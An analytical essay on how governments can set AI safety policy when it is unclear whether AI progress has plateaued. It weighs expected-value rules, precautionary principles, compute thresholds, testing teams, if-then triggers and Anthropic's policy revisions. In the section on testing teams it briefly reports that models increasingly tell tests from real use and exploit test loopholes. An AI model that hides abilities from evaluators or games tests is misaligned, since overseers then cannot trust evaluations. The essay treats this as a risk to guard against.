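Suppose a safety measure costs $C$ and averts a loss $L$, but only if AI keeps improving. If $p$ is the probability of continued progress, the measure is worth taking when

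$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

The plateau story lowers $p$, the chance of continued progress, from 0.85 to 0.76, so it changes the decision only if $C/L$ lies between those two numbers. A measure that costs a fifth of the loss it would avert is worth taking at either value, and would still be worth taking if $p$ fell to 0.25.

If continued progress would bring a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster, and the measure would prevent it, the expected loss averted is $100 million. People's estimates of that probability differ by a factor of ten or more, while the plateau story lowers the expected benefit by only about 11%. An official who cancels the measure because of the story is probably focusing on the smaller uncertainty.

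Many measures would also do some good under a plateau, since criminals can misuse the models that already exist. If a measure averts a smaller loss $M$ in that case, it is worth taking when

$$pL + (1 - p)M > C$$

The table compares two measures that each cost $80 million and would avert a loss of $100 million if AI progress continues. If progress plateaus, the first averts no loss, while the second still averts a loss of $60 million.

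| | Before the story | After the story | After the on-trend measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of continued progress | 85% | 76% | 93% |
| Expected benefit, useless under a plateau | $85 million | $76 million | $93 million |
| Expected benefit, also useful under a plateau | $94 million | $90 million | $97 million |

An official who followed these numbers would approve the first measure, cancel it after reading the newspaper and approve it again after the test. The second measure is worth its cost at all three points. If a measure would prevent losses greater than its cost even under a plateau, officials can adopt it without first settling which forecast is right.

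*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts worked on, cites the speed of passenger aircraft as a precedent for a stall in AI. Aircraft speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots, but airlines still had to inspect their planes.

For a close decision like the first measure, waiting for the next test may be best. After the plateau story, paying for the measure at once would lose $4 million on average. Suppose an on-trend result has an 80% chance if progress continues and a 20% chance under a plateau. Waiting for the result, and paying only if it is on trend, would gain about $8 million on average. Waiting works only if the result arrives soon and the delay costs less than that gain. It could suit a rule that an agency can issue within a month, but not work with a lead time of several years.

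### Weak and strong precaution

Comparing $C$ with $L$ requires a rough idea of both, and nobody has a reliable estimate of $L$ for the worst AI risks. Health and environmental laws often rely instead on the precautionary principle, the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. In *Precautions & nature*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts at least twenty definitions of the principle, from weak ones that no reasonable person could object to, to strong ones that would transform regulation.

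The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Applied to AI, this rules out the argument that governments should do nothing until experts agree whether it has plateaued. But the declaration covers only cost-effective measures, so officials still have to compare costs with benefits.

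Strong versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. *The Precautionary Principle* (2006), a post on a trade-law blog, quotes one under which decision-makers should prevent a risky activity until scientific evidence shows that it will not cause the feared damage. Applied to AI, this could mean that no company may train a more powerful model until it has shown that the model will be safe. News reports of a plateau would make almost no difference under such a rule, because they don't prove that a model is safe. An actual plateau might make safety easier to prove, because a company would have fewer unknown abilities to rule out.

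Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Slowing AI down might delay medical treatments or deprive defenders of tools for finding software flaws. An official who applied the strong principle consistently would also have to demand proof that a slowdown was safe, and nobody could provide that either.

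Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that putting the burden of proof on firms makes clear that they must research the dangers of their products. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes the wider complaint that the precautionary principle is empty in its weak form and irrational in its strong form.

Sunstein's objection holds against a precautionary principle that applies to every choice at once, but it is weaker against a narrower rule that only settles who has to produce the evidence. Medicines regulators, for example, make drug companies show that a new drug is safe enough, even though some patients suffer while they wait. The bigger problem with applying such a rule to AI is that no AI company yet knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe, whereas drug companies know how to run clinical trials. A strict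 burden of proof could therefore amount to a ban, and its supporters ought to defend it as one.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. An earlier edition of their review, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), warned that a sudden leap in capability could make it impossible to reduce the harm.

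A government that knew AI had stalled could avoid this dilemma, because it could wait for better evidence at little risk. But the evidence on whether AI has stalled is often just as thin. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly stop, slow, continue or accelerate, and they called it essential to plan for several of these possibilities.

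The case against acting early is stronger than advocates of precaution sometimes admit. Sarma and colleagues point out that premature or badly designed regulation can favour large companies that can afford lawyers over start-ups that can't, and obstruct people who use AI for defence. It can also deter researchers from projects, and the inventions lost as a result can't be counted. They add that supporters of precaution can defend almost any amount of spending by pointing to a catastrophe. The rule above has the same weakness, since anyone can justify any $C$ by making $L$ large enough.

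Early rules can also rely on the wrong signs of danger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ calculations to train it. Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$. Thresholds like these are still open to arguments about forecasts. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that they rely on scaling laws, because they treat the computation used in training as a sign of what a model can do.

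Training computation has become a less reliable sign of a model's abilities. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that this is partly because the thresholds ignore the computation a model uses when it answers. Training methods also improve. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold each year, with a plausible range of twofold to sixfold. If it falls threefold each year, an ability that once took $10^{25}$ calculations takes about $4 \times 10^{23}$ after three years, far below the European threshold. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also asked whether a law should depend on the size and cost of training or on a system's actual risks.

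*Beyond Training* still describes the thresholds as useful for deciding which models to examine first, and that seems right. A mistaken threshold does little harm if it only prompts an inspection, but if it decides who must follow expensive rules, it could burden the developers of harmless models and miss dangerous models.

Sarma and colleagues recommend measures that would be useful in most futures. For security, they say governments should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building a testing team too early is a much smaller mistake than being unprepared for a dangerous ability. This is a sound argument for cheap preparation, but it doesn't justify an expensive restriction in the same way.

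### Four policies that need no agreed forecast

Some policies can win support from people who disagree about whether AI has plateaued. The table compares four of them.

| Policy | If progress continues | If AI plateaus | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies disclose results to governments | Officials hear early about new abilities | Officials can check that the stall is real | Companies decide what to reveal |
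| Governments keep permanent testing teams | Testers examine each new model | Testers study the misuse of existing models | Tests can miss abilities, and companies may withdraw access |
| Trigger-based rules | Strict duties soon take effect | Companies pay for little except testing | The trigger may be vague, late or aimed at the wrong risk |
| Review dates | Legislators can tighten a rule | Legislators can remove a rule that nobody needs | The review may fall at a misleading moment |

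Disclosure to officials is the most direct remedy for misleading reports of a plateau, because AI companies know about their unreleased models months before anyone else. An official who regularly saw OpenAI's internal results in late 2024 might have learned at the same time about the disappointing Orion model and the reasoning model that followed it.

Biden's executive order, which Trump later revoked, showed that officials could manage reports on large training runs, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), although nobody had tested whether the reports would stay accurate if companies tried to cheat. Sarma and colleagues would most like companies to track how much AI is speeding up their own research. They expect each company to hesitate to share this alone, for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulation, so they suggest an industry-wide agreement.

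Anthropic promised in February 2026 to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones it thinks pose significant extra risk. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund welcome the reports but point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic has to get outside review of a report only in narrow circumstances. A company raising money has reasons to conceal a stall as well as a danger, so voluntary disclosure could mislead officials in either direction.

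Permanent testing teams let governments check what companies tell them. Governments have to set these teams up in advance, since they can't recruit and train specialists in the week that a dangerous model appears. The teams also have to keep updating their tests. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years, and they think annual assessments would be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s.

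Testers can also fail to find an ability that exists. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models only by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to require access, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes. A company could withdraw just when its results became worrying.

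### If a model can do this, then

A trigger-based rule takes effect only when someone observes a stated capability or event. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky illustrates this with a rule about weapons of mass destruction. The trigger is a model that can guide a malicious person through making and releasing such a weapon. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, who would have more than a 10% chance of success with the model's help.

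Once a model can do this, its developer may release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such help, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer can't do both, it must not release the model or even keep it.

Karnofsky presents the rule as a compromise. People who expect dangerous AI soon can support it because they think it will soon force companies to act, while people who think AI has plateaued can support it because they expect it to require little more than regular tests. The strict safeguards become compulsory only if AI has not plateaued, and nobody has to win an argument about forecasts first.

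The timing is harder. Suppose models become dangerous when they can complete hacking projects that take a skilled person 80 hours. Their time horizon doubles every $d$ months, and the safeguards take $m$ months to put in place. For the safeguards to be ready in time, the trigger has to be set at a time horizon of

$$80 \times 2^{-m/d} \text{ hours}$$

Safeguards that take a year and must be ready when models reach 80-hour horizons should be triggered at about 24 hours if horizons double every seven months, or at 10 hours if they double every four months. If a government expects the slower pace and gets the faster one, models will go from 24 hours to 80 in about seven months, and the safeguards will be five months late.

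A trigger-based rule needs an estimate of how fast AI is improving, but not a prediction of when it will become dangerous. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that safeguards become compulsory when tests suggest a model is getting close to the dangerous ability. A small buffer can still fail if there is a sudden jump. If it allowed for only six months of progress, a release seven months ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview was at exploiting software flaws, could pass the trigger and the danger level at the same time.

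Triggers are useless for work with a very long lead time, so governments have to start that work without waiting for one. If training inspectors takes eight years and models' time horizons double every seven months, the trigger would have to be set at a horizon of about 21 seconds, which models passed sometime between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

### What happened to Anthropic's triggers

Anthropic has tried trigger-based rules for longer than any other company, and its experience is discouraging. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, and implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not provide them. The policy did have some effect. Anthropic developed better filters for questions about weapons to meet its own standard, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months.

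But when Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it admitted that the triggers were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing such easy tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

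Williams and Freund explain that the triggers also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached the next level, since doing so could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. The new policy, whose development Karnofsky led, drops the implied promise to pause. It turns several of the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that a company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful ones. Williams and Freund were unhappy about this at first, but decided it was better for Anthropic to be honest about what it would do than to make a promise it would not keep.

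This is evidence against leaving triggers to companies. It is weaker evidence against legal triggers, because a law would bind competitors too and could let someone other than the developer decide when a model had reached the trigger. But a regulator facing the same biology results would have been just as unsure, and a company's lawyers would have exploited that uncertainty.

A list of triggers can also omit the danger that arrives first. Anthropic's old policy listed cyber operations only as something it was still assessing, and the February version removed the references to them. To its credit, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview two months later without a trigger, but a government that relied on the policy's list would have been watching for other dangers.

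Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic triggers for a different reason. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and none of them changed policy dramatically. They would use such milestones to inform regular assessments rather than commit to a response in advance. Anthropic similarly complained in February that government action was not following "organically" as AI crossed thresholds. Officials soon acted in response to a single ability of Mythos, but they had to improvise.

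*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view. It imagines the triggers someone might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive people, and argues that AI has now met or nearly met all of them, so companies should pause. This is a little unfair, because the writer chose the triggers with hindsight. But the post identifies a real problem in people's tendency to find a milestone less alarming once AI has reached it. Committing in advance guards against that, and against false reassurance from reports of a plateau, so it is worth keeping wherever testers can measure the trigger clearly. For vague triggers, Sarma and colleagues' regular assessments are probably the best that governments can do.

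### Review dates and the pause in global warming

A review date obliges legislators to reconsider a rule, and they can repeal it if AI has plateaued. This makes it easier for sceptics to accept the rule. Sarma and colleagues also suggest events that should prompt a review, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

The default outcome if nobody acts on the review matters a lot. A cheap measure that is useful even under a plateau should continue unless legislators repeal it, so that it doesn't lapse by accident after a bad headline when parliament is busy. The case for continuing an expensive restriction that makes sense only if AI keeps advancing is weaker, and such a restriction could reasonably expire unless legislators renew it. Reviews can also weaken rules that turn out to be inconvenient. Between version 1.0 in September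 2023 and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July 2026, Anthropic's policy lost its implied promise to pause.

A review can also come at a misleading moment. A legislative review of a rule in September 2025, for example, would have fallen just after GPT-5's launch and a few months before time horizons grew sharply.

Climate policy went through something similar over a much longer period. Between about 1998 and 2012, while governments were negotiating over climate change, the Earth's surface seemed to warm very little. According to *Reconciling controversies about the 'global warming hiatus'* (2017), a paper in *Nature*, this made the public doubt how well scientists understood the climate. Risbey (2018) counts more than two hundred articles on the supposed pause, most of which compared a trend over a decade or two with other periods or with models.

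Much of the disagreement about the warming pause came from different definitions of a pause and different temperature data. Inside Climate News' *Global Warming ‘Hiatus’ Is Debunked Again by Researchers* explains that natural variation can also hide the underlying trend for 14 years. By the time the *Nature* paper came out, 2016 had become the warmest year on record. A government that had relaxed its climate policy because of the pause would have been responding mostly to noise.

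The comparison with climate change supports caution about short runs of data, but it is not a reason to be confident that AI will keep improving. Climate scientists had more than a century of temperature records and a good physical explanation for the warming. AI researchers have a few years of measurements and no theory implying that progress must continue, so a real plateau in AI is much more plausible than a real end to warming was.

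Unlike the climate, AI progress can also respond to what people say about it. Sarma and colleagues point out that pessimistic forecasts can reduce investment in AI and so slow progress. A false report of a plateau could therefore become partly true if enough investors believed it. Officials who want to know whether that is happening should watch spending on chips and training runs as well as test scores.
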